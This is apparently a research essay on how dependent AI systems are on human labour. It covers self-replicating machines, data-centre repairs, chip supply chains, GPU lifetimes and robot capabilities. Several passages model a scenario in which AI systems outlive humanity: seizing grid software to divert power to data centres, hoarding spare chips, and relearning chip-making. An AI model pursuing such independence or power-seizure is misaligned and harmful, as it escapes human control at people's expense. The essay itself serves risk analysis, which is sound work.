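Adrian Bowyer, an engineer at the University of Bath, planned RepRap as a printer that would make a kit of plastic parts for another printer and leave the assembly to people. He reasoned that machines can make objects accurately and without a break but are bad at manual tasks that a small child finds easy. The new printer's owner would buy the remaining parts and put it together, and in return would have a machine that could make other useful things.

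Jones, Haufe and colleagues (2011) report in *RepRap* that the first machine printed the plastic parts for a second one in 2008, and that the copy worked just as well. The copy first printed a belt tensioner for itself. The second version of the design, called Mendel, needs 1,110 millilitres of printed plastic. Printing this takes roughly 60 to 75 hours at the machine's usual speed of 15 to 19 millilitres an hour, not including the time people spend on assembly.

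The share of itself that RepRap makes depends on how one counts. The basic figures come from Sells's doctoral thesis, *Towards a Self-Manufacturing Rapid Prototyping Machine*. RepRap prints 48 percent of its parts, excluding nuts, bolts and washers. These fasteners make up 73 percent of all the parts, and including them lowers the printed share to 13 percent. Jones and colleagues point out that owners could glue the machine together instead. The share would then return to about half, though the only new printed parts would be some small pegs to hold the pieces in place. Replacing the ball bearings in the Mendel model with plain ones raises the share to 57 percent. The RepRap project's website gives a figure of 70 percent.

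Printed parts make up a much smaller share of the machine by weight than by count. The plastic weighs about 1.24 grams per millilitre, so a solid set of Mendel parts would weigh about 1.4 kilograms, a fifth of the 7-kilogram machine. In the first version, which weighed 14 kilograms, printed parts made up about a tenth. The share by weight roughly doubled between versions because the bought parts were lighter. The amount of printed plastic fell slightly, and the share by count stayed at 48 percent.

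Owners still have to buy the steel rods, screws, belts, bearings, motors, power supply, electronics and the plastic for printing. They also need an instrument such as digital callipers to adjust the copy, or it may be less accurate than the machine that printed it. The project expected later versions to print their own circuits, but not the chips.

With people doing this work, the machines spread quickly. There were four RepRaps at the start of 2008 and about 4,500 RepRaps and related printers two and a half years later, or about ten doublings. Nobody knows how many were true copies, because the total includes printers that can make parts for a RepRap but not for themselves. The project's best evidence of the machines' spread was sales of kits for the electronics, which the machines could not make. Those sales gave a minimum figure of 3,000.

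### Making parts and putting them together

The table lists these systems in order of how finished their inputs were, from most to least. The frog cells come first because each has its own energy supply and, once in a heap, develops without further help.

| System | Inputs | What the system did | Time per copy | Generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frog-cell clusters (2021) | Living cells | Pushed cells into heaps | About a week | 1 or 2; up to 4 with C-shaped parents |
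| Toy trains (1958) | Self-propelled cars with sensors and instructions | Switched cars onto sidings | Depended on when the right cars passed | Until cars or sidings ran out |
| Columbia's bars (2024) | Battery-powered magnetic bars, steered by a person | Lifted six bars into a pyramid | About 10 minutes | 1, with one bar missing |
| Cube robots (2005) | Cubes with motors, magnets and processors; power from the table | Stacked cubes | 2.5 minutes | 1 |
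| Penrose blocks (1957) | Shaped wooden blocks; shaking | Hooked blocks into pairs | Depended on chance collisions | Until loose blocks ran out |
| RepRap (2008) | Plastic filament; bought metal parts, motors and electronics | Printed 13 to 48 percent of its parts, by count | 60 to 75 hours of printing, plus assembly by a person | At least 1; later ones uncounted |

Assembly looks quick here because the builders did most of the hard work when they made the parts. Each cube already contains a motor and a magnet, so it only needs to end up next to another cube. Jones and colleagues also describe two robots from the early 2000s, which suggest that assembly is harder with simpler parts. Suthakorn and colleagues built a robot that could assemble a replica from large subsystems in 135 seconds, using three assembly stations. Moses designed a machine to build its copy from sixteen types of snap-together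 part, but it was not stiff enough and needed a person's help to finish.

Von Neumann warned in 1949 that parts could be too simple as well as too complex, leaving the designer stuck on other questions. According to the Foresight Institute's *Feynman's Path to Nanotech Part 3*, most published designs either started from complex subsystems or became too complicated to complete.

We can therefore learn something from these machines about how hard assembly is, but very little about how hard it is to make parts. Five of the six systems in the table make none of their own parts. RepRap makes only the easiest ones, plastic shapes with no wiring or moving pieces inside, and takes days to do so, whereas the cube robots' builders made the parts in advance. None of these projects attempted phase C of NASA's plan, in which the robot makes its own parts. *Feasibility* predicted that this phase would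 be much harder than the assembly phases before it.

### Difficulty or neglect

The record may be this thin because the problem is very hard. Sipper wrote in *Go Forth* (2001) that self-replication had proved so difficult that most researchers studied it on computers instead. His family tree of the field in *Fifty Years* is also mostly work on grids like von Neumann's. *Machines making other machines* (2005), a news report on research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described physical replicators as delicate and rare, and attributed this to engineering problems. The failed pyramids and shrinking frog-cell clusters fit this explanation, because replication was unreliable even with finished parts.

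The other explanation is that few people tried. In 1956 the mathematician Edward Moore proposed a machine that would copy itself from air, water and soil. *From Idea to Reality* gives his cost estimate as 50 to 70 million dollars over five to ten years if all went well, and hundreds of millions over several decades if it did not. The lower estimate would be roughly 600 million dollars today. None of the projects described here came close to that scale. NASA's entire 1980 summer study cost less than a million dollars and built no hardware. Soon afterwards the robotics pioneer Charles Rosen tried to interest the US National Science Foundation in self-replicating robots, but Freitas and Merkle report that it never funded the idea. They call the field underfunded, though as advocates of the research they would be likely to hold that view.

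Many of the builders were not trying to create an independent industry. Penrose wanted to understand how life might have begun, and a few wooden blocks were enough to demonstrate his idea. Bowyer thought full independence was a poor goal for a machine on Earth, since almost every living species depends on others.

Researchers neglected self-replicating machines partly because they expected them to be difficult to build. An engineer at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory suggested a prize for the first self-replicating system but could not interest his colleagues. The head of the laboratory's robotics work reportedly considered self-replication too difficult, too slow to develop and unnecessary for the laboratory's missions.

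Cheap human labour explains RepRap's design fairly well. Mendel's materials cost about 350 euros, and its owners were happy to assemble it themselves, while a robot that could assemble it would have cost far more than the printer. A lack of machine intelligence explains less about these machines' limits. Better AI might have steered Columbia's bars more reliably, and it could help with design, as the algorithm did for the frog cells. But the trains, cubes and printer already ran on simple programs, and a better program would not have given any of them a way to make a motor.

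Neglect seems a better explanation than difficulty for the absence of large demonstrations, since none of these projects spent Moore's budget and failed. The difficulty of the task is still largely unmeasured, so the record is weak evidence that AI would depend on people for long, and no reason to expect that the dependence would be short. A modern robot that could assemble a RepRap from its kit would combine making parts with assembling them for the first time among these machines, but people would still have to supply the motors and chips.

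## What keeps today's AI systems running

People supply AI with much more than motors and chips, but nobody has published a complete account of their work. In her conversation with Lee, Cotra wished for a map of this work, from mines to data centres, showing which tasks people do and which ones machines do. She guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people.

### Repairs in the data centre

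Large data centres contain tens of thousands of AI chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), and something fails every few hours. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that a Meta training run on about 16,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days. About 78 percent of the stoppages had confirmed or suspected hardware causes. Software handled all but three of the stoppages without significant help from engineers. Such software can restart a job on healthy machines but cannot replace broken parts.

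*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that a later training job at Meta, on about 32,000 GPUs, had 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers. The faults that corrupted calculations were the hardest to find. Engineers traced 37 interruptions of this kind to seven servers, and the investigations took from several hours to several days. AI systems might well take over this kind of diagnosis, since it mostly requires reasoning about data.

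Other faults need someone to notice them and act. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,168 GPUs at the University of Illinois over 855 days. Their host machines were available 99.5 percent of the time, or down for about seven minutes a day. Some errors cleared only after a reset or a reboot, and staff replaced GPUs that kept reporting memory faults. During the testing period, one memory error persisted for 17 days because nobody was monitoring for it. The whole system went down eight times because of network faults, file-system errors, maintenance and a tornado that disturbed the power supply, but never because of a GPU.

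The best available estimate of how much physical work would remain if robots did all the repairs is for data centres in orbit, which technicians cannot easily reach. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (Turyshev, 2026) models a one-megawatt cluster built from about 200 standard cartridges that a robot can replace. The cluster needs roughly 400 operations a year, which take 560 to 700 robot-hours. Only about 70 of these operations deal with parts that have failed or worn out. The rest are planned upgrades, which an AI population trying only to survive could skip.

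At the same rates, a one-gigawatt data centre would need 560,000 to 700,000 robot-hours a year, which 80 to 100 robots could provide if each worked 7,000 hours. The supply of parts looks like a bigger problem. In the nominal case, the cluster needs about 6.6 tons of deliveries per megawatt each year, or 6,600 tons for a gigawatt, though upgrades account for much of this.

The robots would also get stuck. Turyshev wants no more than about one operation in a thousand to need outside help after the robots have retried it and tried other tools. At 400,000 operations a year, that would be up to about 400 cases. The model's cost estimates include permanent human staff once a site reaches somewhere between several hundred megawatts and a gigawatt. All these figures rest on assumed failure rates. Today's data centres have no such cartridges, so they would probably be harder for robots to maintain.

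### From power stations to quartz mines

Beyond the data centre, the supply chain spans many countries, but a few companies dominate some stages. The figures in this table are approximate.

| Link | What people do | Suppliers, staffing and lead times |
|---|---|---|
| Power stations and grid | Handle fuel, inspect and repair plant, restore lines after storms | A few dozen staff at a gas plant, several hundred at a nuclear plant; new large transformers take two to four years |
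| Chip factories | Maintain and adjust machines, trace defects | TSMC of Taiwan makes most advanced AI chips and has over 80,000 employees; a wafer takes around three months to process |
| Memory chips | Much the same work as in other chip factories | Three companies make nearly all the fast memory that AI chips use |
| Lithography machines | Assemble, install, align and service them | ASML of the Netherlands is the only commercial supplier of the most advanced type, which has over 100,000 parts |
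| Silicon wafers | Grow, slice and polish crystals | Five companies make most of them |
| High-purity quartz | Mine and purify it | Mines around Spruce Pine, North Carolina, supply most of the world's |
| Chemicals and gases | Purify, test and deliver them | Light-sensitive coatings keep for about six to twelve months |
| Mining and transport | Drill, drive, load ships, repair machinery | A new mine commonly takes more than ten years |

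Wafer manufacturers use very pure quartz for the crucibles in which they melt silicon. The silicon itself comes from more ordinary quartz, which chemical plants refine, though Cotra's outline in Planned Obsolescence has robots turning high-purity quartz into wafers. The crucibles wear out quickly, so an AI population with plenty of silicon could still be unable to make wafers if it ran out of crucibles.

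Leading chip factories have automated much of their routine work. Vehicles on overhead rails carry sealed boxes of wafers between machines, and software decides where each box goes next. Lee supposed that people were no longer needed for most routine tasks in these plants, and that companies still employ them because machines sometimes need fixing. In gas power stations, too, automatic controls keep the turbines at the right speed, while people inspect and repair them. A solar farm can run for weeks without anyone on site.

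It is hard to say how automated a chip plant is. Cotra mentioned finding out how physically automated TSMC is as a possible research project. Even a careful count of tasks might mislead, given Lee's point about the last 1 percent of a job.

### What would stop first

If everyone vanished tomorrow and left AI systems with today's robots, electricity would fail first. The timings are rough, but many coal plants would stop within hours or days as they ran out of prepared fuel or shut down after a minor fault. Gas plants could last longer if pipeline pressure held. Nuclear reactors hold enough fuel for a year or more, but their safety systems shut them down when something goes wrong, such as the loss of the surrounding grid. Some hydroelectric dams might run for weeks or months.

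Each power plant that shut down would put more strain on the rest, and the grid would probably collapse within days or weeks. Restarting a grid from a complete blackout takes crews at many sites. Data centres have batteries that last for minutes and diesel generators, commonly with enough fuel for a day or two. After that the AI systems would stop, although their chips would still work.

AI systems that controlled the grid's software could delay a loss of power to the data centres. They could disconnect most customers, who would no longer need the power, and send the data centres the output of a few dams or reactors. The supply would last until a line came down or a valve jammed somewhere no robot could reach.

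A data centre with its own solar panels and batteries would not need the grid. Running one megawatt day and night takes around five megawatts of panels in a reasonably sunny place, so the AI population might have to shrink greatly. But panels can last thirty years, and a small population with a few capable robots could bring in working panels and batteries from elsewhere. How long such a population could keep running would depend on how long its equipment lasted.

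Chip factories would deteriorate much sooner than the chips they had already made. When the power failed, half-finished wafers would spoil and the clean rooms would become contaminated. Within a year, many of the chemicals would expire. An AI population could therefore have working processors for years but within months lose any easy way of making more. To avoid this, it would have to keep the factories powered and maintained from the first day.

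### How often AI chips fail

The most widely quoted failure rate for AI chips is 9 percent a year, which a report from the news agency AFP, carried by SpaceDaily, attributes to Meta's Llama study. The figure seems to come from the training run on 16,384 GPUs. DatacenterDynamics lists 148 interruptions from faulty GPUs and 72 from their memory, which together equal 1.3 percent of the number of GPUs in 54 days, or 9 percent over a year. But the same article attributes 30.1 percent of the 419 interruptions to faulty GPUs, which would be 126 rather than 148 and would make the annual rate about 8 percent.

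Many of the GPUs involved in these interruptions may have worked again after a reset, and one faulty GPU could have caused several interruptions. So 9 percent is probably too high an estimate of how many chips fail permanently, at least for new ones.

Some published figures are higher because they count more kinds of failure. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won’t limit AI scaling* states that an H100 fails about once in 50,000 hours, or about 17 times a year for every 100 GPUs. Dividing all 419 of the Llama interruptions among the GPUs gives nearly the same figure, but those include network and software faults. Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes with 100,000 GPUs, or about 29 a year per 100. According to *ReviveMoE* (2026), IBM found hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent a month in its AI clusters, or 22 to 46 percent over a year. Many of these failures required repair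 by the vendor, so the equipment was not necessarily lost, but those repairs would be unavailable without people.

The best long record comes from Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory that ran from 2012 to 2019. *SSH-Net* (2026) analyses 19,319 of its GPUs. Of these, 3,093 first failed with an uncorrectable memory error and 1,127 by losing their connection to the rest of the machine. *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (2023) notes that both were typical signs of a failing resistor on the GPU's circuit board and often led to replacement. The two kinds of failure together affected 22 percent of the GPUs in nearly seven years, or about 3.5 percent a year. The true rate would be somewhat higher if some GPUs were in use for only part of that time.

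Cooling made a large difference. Cold air entered Titan's cabinets from below, and GPUs at the top failed more often. In *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, software engineer Sean Goedecke uses survival curves to report that more than 95 percent of the GPUs in the lowest and best-cooled of the three stacked cages survived three years. After six years, over 90 percent of the GPUs nearest the bottom of that cage were still working, compared with just over 60 percent of those at its top. The average loss was therefore less than 2 percent a year at the bottom of the cage and about 8 percent a year at the top.

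### Worn out or out of date

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, estimates that a GPU lasts five to seven years. The estimate appears in a post arguing that an AI system that killed everyone would also doom itself. A short GPU lifetime supports this argument because it would leave the system little time to learn how to make replacements.

Owners keep their machines for roughly five to seven years, which *Green HPC* (2024) also gives as the typical service life of a supercomputer. At the French supercomputer Jean Zay, GPUs spend five or six years in intensive use, busy 85 to 94 percent of the time. But they then move to lighter duties for several more years, and *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) assumes they last ten years in total.

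Owners often retire chips that still work. *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025), from Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, explains that each new generation does more computing per watt, and a data centre can draw only so much power. An old chip therefore uses electricity that could do more computing in a new one, and eventually it may bring in less money than its power and cooling cost. According to Goedecke, Titan could have kept running but was replaced by a newer machine, Summit, for this reason.

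The same effect appears in second-hand prices. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) tracked two older Nvidia GPUs and found that by March 2026, the V100 had lost 99.4 percent of its launch price and cost 60 dollars, while the newer A100 had lost 84 percent. The researchers were still able to use such cheap GPUs to run a model with 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model.

Much of the public argument about chip lifetimes is about money. The investor Michael Burry believes a realistic life is two or three years, and has accused technology companies of spreading the cost of their chips over too long a period. Companies typically use four to six years in their accounts, according to National Law Review. In 2025 Amazon shortened its estimate for some servers, while Meta lengthened its own. These are mostly disagreements about how long a chip will be worth running when better ones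 are for sale, so they are little help in estimating how long chips would stay in use if nobody were making better ones.

Another claim is that heavily used GPUs physically last three years at most. Goedecke traced it to an anonymous Google employee, quoted in what was apparently a paid interview for investors. Google itself has said that it has eight-year-old AI chips running at full utilisation. In February 2026 the head of Amazon's cloud business said that it had never retired a server with A100s, which Nvidia introduced in 2020. Executives have reasons to make their equipment sound durable, but Titan's record also suggests that GPUs can last longer than three years.

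The physical life of a well-cooled GPU therefore seems to be longer than five to seven years, though how much longer is less clear. H100s have been shipping only since late 2022, so nobody will have a ten-year record for them until 2032. They also draw much more power than Titan's GPUs did, and Gil Luria, a financial analyst quoted by SpaceDaily, thinks AI processors fail more often than older ones because they run so hot.

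### How long the existing chips would last

If a share *r* of the remaining chips fails each year and none are replaced, a stock of *N* chips falls to *N*(1 − *r*)^*t* after *t* years. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, cites Nvidia's statement that it had shipped 4 million GPUs of the H100's generation and 3 million of the next generation by October 2025, excluding China. The table starts from those 7 million.

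| Annual loss | Basis for the rate | Half gone after | Left after 10 years | Left after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Titan's best-cooled GPUs | 34 years | 5.7 million | 4.7 million |
| 4% | Titan's average, rounded up | 17 years | 4.7 million | 3.1 million |
| 9% | Interruptions in Meta's Llama run | 7 years | 2.7 million | 1.1 million |
| 22% | IBM's lower monthly rate | 3 years | 0.6 million | 0.05 million |

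The real stock is already much larger. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, the chip company Broadcom shipped Google-designed processors with as much computing power as 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI.

A shrinking stock of GPUs could remain useful for a long time. If 9 percent failed each year, about 700,000 of the 7 million GPUs would still work after 24 years. That is more than forty times as many as Meta used to train its largest Llama 3 model, and running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one.

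The calculation assumes a constant failure rate, but the rate may rise because parts that wear out, like Titan's resistors, fail more often with age. That would make the later numbers in the table too high. The chips also need other equipment. The Jean Zay assessment assumes lifetimes of nine years for data storage, twenty for the cooling system and twenty-five for the power equipment. Robots would have to repair this equipment or salvage replacements to keep working chips in use.

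### What chip workers know

Whether twenty years would be enough depends on how hard it is to restart a chip factory. Lee guessed that the rest of humanity might need decades if all the industry's workers disappeared. His reason was that thousands of people in Taiwan look after very specific things, such as the settings a particular machine needs to avoid a particular problem. The machine might still contain the settings, but not the reasons for them or what to do when they stop working. AI Impacts likewise describes much of this knowledge as local and hard for outsiders to understand. Engineers pass it on through apprenticeship, and other organisations have struggled to copy it.

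TSMC's factory in Arizona offers some evidence. The company announced it in 2020 and planned to begin production in 2024. In 2023 it postponed the start to 2025, and its chairman blamed a shortage of workers skilled enough to install the equipment. TSMC had already trained hundreds of American engineers in Taiwan, and it sent experienced technicians from there to Arizona. The factory began volume production in late 2024, and TSMC said the share of usable chips was comparable to that at its Taiwanese plants.

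The knowledge was hard to find in Arizona, and its absence threatened to delay TSMC by about a year, but TSMC solved the problem by moving the people who had it. This supports Lee's view that the knowledge is in people's heads, but doesn't show how long it would take to rediscover without them. The delay is also an imperfect measure, because TSMC was building on an unfamiliar site, with American contractors and rules. Its first factory in Japan started production in December 2024, less than three years after construction began, but that factory makes older types of chip, and Japan already had many experienced chip workers and suppliers.

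Cotra first replied that companies will train AI systems on this work because it would be profitable. Lee was not sure it would be. Automation would save the salaries of several thousand people, but he asked whether a factory would run much faster without them. Cotra answered that the profit would come from building more factories. AI companies want more chips than TSMC can make, and a shortage of trained staff limits how quickly it can expand. Lee agreed that more factories would be profitable and that companies would try to automate the work.

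Collier's doubt about firms further up the supply chain remains. The few experienced workers at a crucible maker, for example, may cost very little compared with the effort of replacing them. Training AI systems to do chip-makers' work also requires access to the details of their processes, which they treat as valuable secrets and might not want to share with an AI company. Chip-makers could train their own systems, but the knowledge would then be scattered among many firms, and an AI population that had to run the entire chain would need to bring it together.

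Her second reply is that more general AI systems could learn unfamiliar tasks by reading and by trial and error. Human engineers first learned to make chips this way, and AI systems would have the advantage of a working design to copy.

However, even a very capable AI system could not eliminate the time that trial and error takes in a chip factory. If a wafer takes three months to process, a team that waits for each result before changing anything gets four attempts a year. Engineers speed this up by testing many variations at once, or by repeating only a few of the hundreds of steps. AI systems could do the same and also plan better experiments. But some attempts would damage equipment, and the AI systems would also need to restart the firms that once supplied spare parts. AI Impacts adds that an AI system could not be confident that it could run the whole chain until it had tried.

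Neither reply shows that Lee's estimate is wrong. The first is more convincing if companies have years to automate the industry while its workers are still there to correct mistakes. If AI systems had to learn everything after those workers were gone, their own chips would be failing in the meantime. If learning took twenty years and they could not repair any failed GPUs, they would still have about 3 million of the original 7 million at Titan's average failure rate, or about 50,000 at the lower of IBM's rates.

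### Making the chips last

A reader who commented on the AI Impacts post complained that it overlooked obvious ways of reducing these difficulties. AI systems could run their chips slowly and keep them cool and free of dust. Data centres have less reason to do this when they expect to replace their chips in a few years. AI systems could also leave most of the chips switched off. If 700,000 of the 7 million GPUs were running and 9 percent of those failed each year, the other 6.3 million could replace the failures for a hundred years. This assumes that chips do not deteriorate in storage, which nobody has tested over anything close to a century.

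AI systems could take spare parts from homes and offices as well as data centres. Smaller models and more efficient code, which Cotra suggested as ways for AI systems to multiply without new hardware, would also let them do more with fewer working machines. Analysts at the research firm Alpine Macro, cited in Fortune (2025), pointed out that updates written for newer chips can also make older ones faster. But smaller models are usually less capable, and AI systems trying to relearn chip-making would have reasons to keep their best models running.

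Older designs would make new chips much easier to produce. TSMC made both the V100 and the A100 without ASML's most advanced lithography machines, which it began to use in volume only in 2019. An AI population using chips of that kind could do without the most complicated machine in the supply chain, though it would use more electricity for the same work. It could simplify production further by drawing circuits with a beam of electrons. Laboratories already use this method for very fine patterns, but it is far too slow for a company that has to compete on price. An AI population with no competitors could make up for the slow speed by building a great many of these machines.

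These older methods all still need the rest of the factory. Even making a V100 requires very pure wafers, hundreds of processing steps, a reliable supply of chemicals, and robots that can repair broken equipment.

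## Robots: what they can do and how fast they can be made

Factories already use millions of robots, but most of these are arms that stand in one place and repeat a programmed movement. They cannot climb a pylon or find out why a pump has stopped. Many companies are developing humanoids for work like that. These robots have two arms and usually two legs, and could in principle use the same tools, ladders and doorways as people.

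Few humanoids do industrial work so far. Makers shipped more than 22,000 in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier, according to the market research firm Counterpoint Research (2026). Over 60 percent went to entertainment, research and the collection of training data. Manufacturing and logistics together took about 4,000, or 13 percent and 5 percent of the total. Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026) reports that the same firm later counted over 38,000 shipped in nine months. The growth came mainly from shops, amusement parks and other services, while most industrial projects were still experimental.

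In one of the longer factory trials, a humanoid robot called Figure 02 picked up metal parts and set them in place for welding at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. According to MixNews' *Роботы делают роботов* (2026), BMW says the robot helped produce more than 30,000 cars over ten months of 2025. The robot's maker, Figure AI, counted about 1,250 hours of operation, roughly seven months of full-time work for one employee. Both companies have an interest in the result, and the robot did only one narrow job.

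### Hands and touch

Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company that created the Roomba vacuum cleaner and has built humanoids since the 1990s, believes that today's companies are training their humanoids in a way that cannot work. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), he calls it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect humanoids to match people at manual work within decades. His current company makes wheeled warehouse robots, so he also has a commercial reason to doubt humanoids.

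The most common robot hand is still a pair of parallel fingers that open and close, a design from the 1960s. Engineers have built many hands with jointed fingers, but Brooks says none has been strong and durable enough for real industrial use. A human hand, by contrast, has about 17,000 pressure receptors in its hairless skin, including around 1,000 at each fingertip.

Brooks describes an experiment at Umeå University in Sweden in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After researchers numbed her fingertips, it took her four times as long. She fumbled repeatedly and could not pick up a match that had fallen on the table, although she could see it and still feel the forces in her muscles and the rest of her hand.

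Figure AI and Tesla hope that robots will learn manual skills from videos of people at work, but video does not record touch. Brooks accepts that AI systems learned to recognise speech, label images and write fluently from very large datasets, but engineers already knew how to record sound, pictures and text. They also prepared the data to suit human senses, for example by splitting speech into frequency bands. Nobody has an equivalent technology for recording and replaying touch. Brooks concludes that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away.

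Readers raised two good objections to the essay. One pointed to Kim Stenger, who was born without a sense of touch but lives independently and works as a law clerk. Brooks replied that her dexterity is very different from other people's and well short of what factory jobs require. Another reader suggested that robots could use different sensors, such as infrared or ultrasound. Brooks did not dispute this, and said he was arguing only against learning from ordinary cameras. His essay therefore gives more reason to doubt one training method than to expect touch to hold robots back for decades. A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology is already collecting touch data with a wearable device that holds a robot hand about ten centimetres from the wearer's own. The robot hand copies the wearer's finger movements while its sensors record what it touches.

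Robots have also done more without good touch than some of Brooks's examples suggest. His colleague Benjie Holson guessed in 2025 that robots trained by demonstration were accurate to between one and three centimetres. He proposed fifteen test tasks that any eight-year-old can do, such as cleaning peanut butter off one's own hand. That December, the company Physical Intelligence reported that its robots, which have simple grippers, had managed several of the tasks, including opening a lock with a key. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, also mentions this company's precise work as a case of software making up for limited hardware. These are the company's own demonstrations, and no widely accepted test of dexterity lets outsiders compare its robots with others.

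### Machines under remote control

Cotra thinks poor control limits robots more than poor bodies do, as it did with self-driving cars. Putting a person in control can test this. If a skilled operator can do a job through a machine, its body is good enough for that job, and better AI could replace the operator.

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving, argues that decades of experience show hardware is not what holds robots back. People have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s. They have also built underwater structures with remotely controlled submersibles and performed surgery through robots. Amputees farm and weld with split hooks, which are two rigid fingers worked by a cable, and Binder considers today's robot hands better than these hooks.

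These cases are good evidence that crude hands can do a lot when an intelligent operator controls them. But some of the operators could feel force, which video doesn't convey. Early manipulators for radioactive material linked the operator's hand mechanically to the gripper, so the operator could feel resistance, and a split hook's cable also transmits some force to its wearer. Surgical robots are better evidence, because for many years the most common ones gave surgeons almost no feeling of force, and surgeons learned to judge it by eye. However, these robots are very expensive, and people have to prepare and service them.

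Remote control of humanoids has been less impressive. Holson notes that operators struggle to do much more with the robot's fingers than open and close them, and usually feel no force at the wrist. The poor dexterity could come from the controls as much as from the hands.

Binder also expects companies to redesign the work. A robot does not need fingers to hold a drill if the drill is bolted to its arm. Lee similarly concedes that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks if people rebuilt the world's machines with bigger knobs. Redesign would be easiest in new factories. In an existing chip plant, robots would have to service cramped equipment designed for human technicians, at least until they could replace it.

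Neither side treats a shortage of computing power as the main obstacle. Coefficient Giving cites an Epoch AI finding that the largest models for robot manipulation are trained with about 1 percent of the computing power used for leading models in other fields. These models seem to be short of data, and more robots in service would supply more of it. Brooks would reply that most of that data is the wrong kind.

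The disagreement affects how soon advanced AI could stop depending on humans. If cameras and simple force sensors are enough for skilled work, a software update could make robots already in use far more capable. If skilled work requires much better hands, companies would have to develop those hands and fit them to each robot, and the robots already built would be worth less.

Brooks also argues that walking robots are dangerous to people nearby. Humanoids keep their balance with powerful motors, and when one falls, its legs can swing with great force. A robot twice as tall has about eight times the mass and needs at least eight times the energy. Brooks advises people to stay three metres away from a full-sized humanoid, and he does not expect regulators to allow current designs to work among people. This could slow the spread of humanoids in ordinary workplaces. It would matter less in a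 factory without people, although a falling robot could still damage equipment. Many robots could also use wheels instead of legs.

### Breakdowns and repair

A dexterous robot would still be of little use if it kept breaking down. Lee contrasts the human body, which can work for decades, with a prototype that might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a charge and need repair after a few days. He attributes the slow spread of Starship's delivery robots partly to maintenance, though they did not need any major advance in hardware.

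Lee draws a related lesson from the self-driving car company Waymo. Ten years ago its software handled about 99 percent of situations correctly, but nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99 percent, which meant eliminating 99 of every 100 remaining failures. Now that the cars work, Waymo still needs years to build more of them and get permission to run them. He thinks it would take another ten to twenty years to get from a working prototype of a humanoid robot with human abilities to at least 100 million affordable, easily repaired ones.

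Makers of humanoid robots publish little about how long their machines run between failures. Figure AI said the forearm was one of the parts most likely to fail on its robots at BMW, but did not give a failure rate. The Chinese company UBTECH says its Walker S2 can change its own battery in about three minutes, so it needs a person's attention for one less reason. Conventional factory arms seem much more durable, and their makers commonly claim tens of thousands of hours between failures. But these arms are bolted to the floor and don't need to carry batteries or keep their balance.

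Poor durability might not prevent companies from buying robots. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot that works around the clock and replaces someone paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. It would be a bargain even if it lasted only a year. Factories have bought few humanoids, which suggests that current ones cannot do the work as well as a person, though it does not show whether their hands or their control is to blame.

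Frequent breakdowns need not stop AI systems from maintaining their own robots. If each of 1,000 robots broke down once a week and another robot needed four hours to repair it, the repairs would take 4,000 hours a week. Twenty-four robots working day and night could do them. Lee himself said that an AI population that needed only a thousand robots could cope with weekly breakdowns.

The spare parts would be a bigger burden. If every breakdown uses up a motor, a robot with thirty motors would need thirty replacements in about seven months. The network would have to make these just to keep its existing robots working. Repair is also hard to automate because faults vary so much. A robot that can install a new motor on an assembly line may not be able to get a broken one out of a bent arm.

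Lee thinks that, for now, it is usually cheaper to buy a simple, durable machine that does 90 percent of a job and pay a person to do the rest, such as carrying parts to it. He would therefore see a rapid rise in the number of humanoid robots as an early warning that AI might become independent sooner than he expects, even if the robots were not very good. Cotra would also count specialised machines, and would look for improvements in robot hands and for robots taking over more of the tasks in AI's supply chain.

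### How fast output could grow

Denain and Rivière estimated how quickly manufacturers could supply robots if a sudden advance made them useful for most manual work. They looked at recent growth and at how industries had responded to past emergencies, then checked the results against the time it takes to build factories and the supply of parts. Their estimates of current production are:

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 trend |
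|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robot arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |

Denain and Rivière put little weight on the growth rate for humanoids, because doubling output is easy from a base of a few hundred robots, and most buyers have wanted them for research or marketing. If the trend continued to 2031, output would reach about 75 million humanoids a year.

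The counts are uncertain. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* matches Epoch AI's figure, but Fortune (2026) cites a count of just over 13,000 from the research firm Omdia. Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* gives 14,400 for Chinese manufacturers alone, about 80% of the world total, which implies a total of about 18,000. Counterpoint Research projects more than 50,000 for 2026, about three times its 2025 figure. Growth at that rate would double the count in a little over seven months, slightly slower than the earlier trend.

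Production of robot arms may be growing faster than the table suggests. The Free Press Journal's *China's UBTECH Opens World's First 10,000-Unit Humanoid Robot Factory* quotes official statistics showing that China made 635,056 industrial robots in the first seven months of 2026, up 28.5 percent from a year earlier. That exceeds Epoch AI's worldwide estimate for all of 2025, so the two sources probably count different machines. At China's reported growth rate, output would double in less than three years.

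#### Wartime surges

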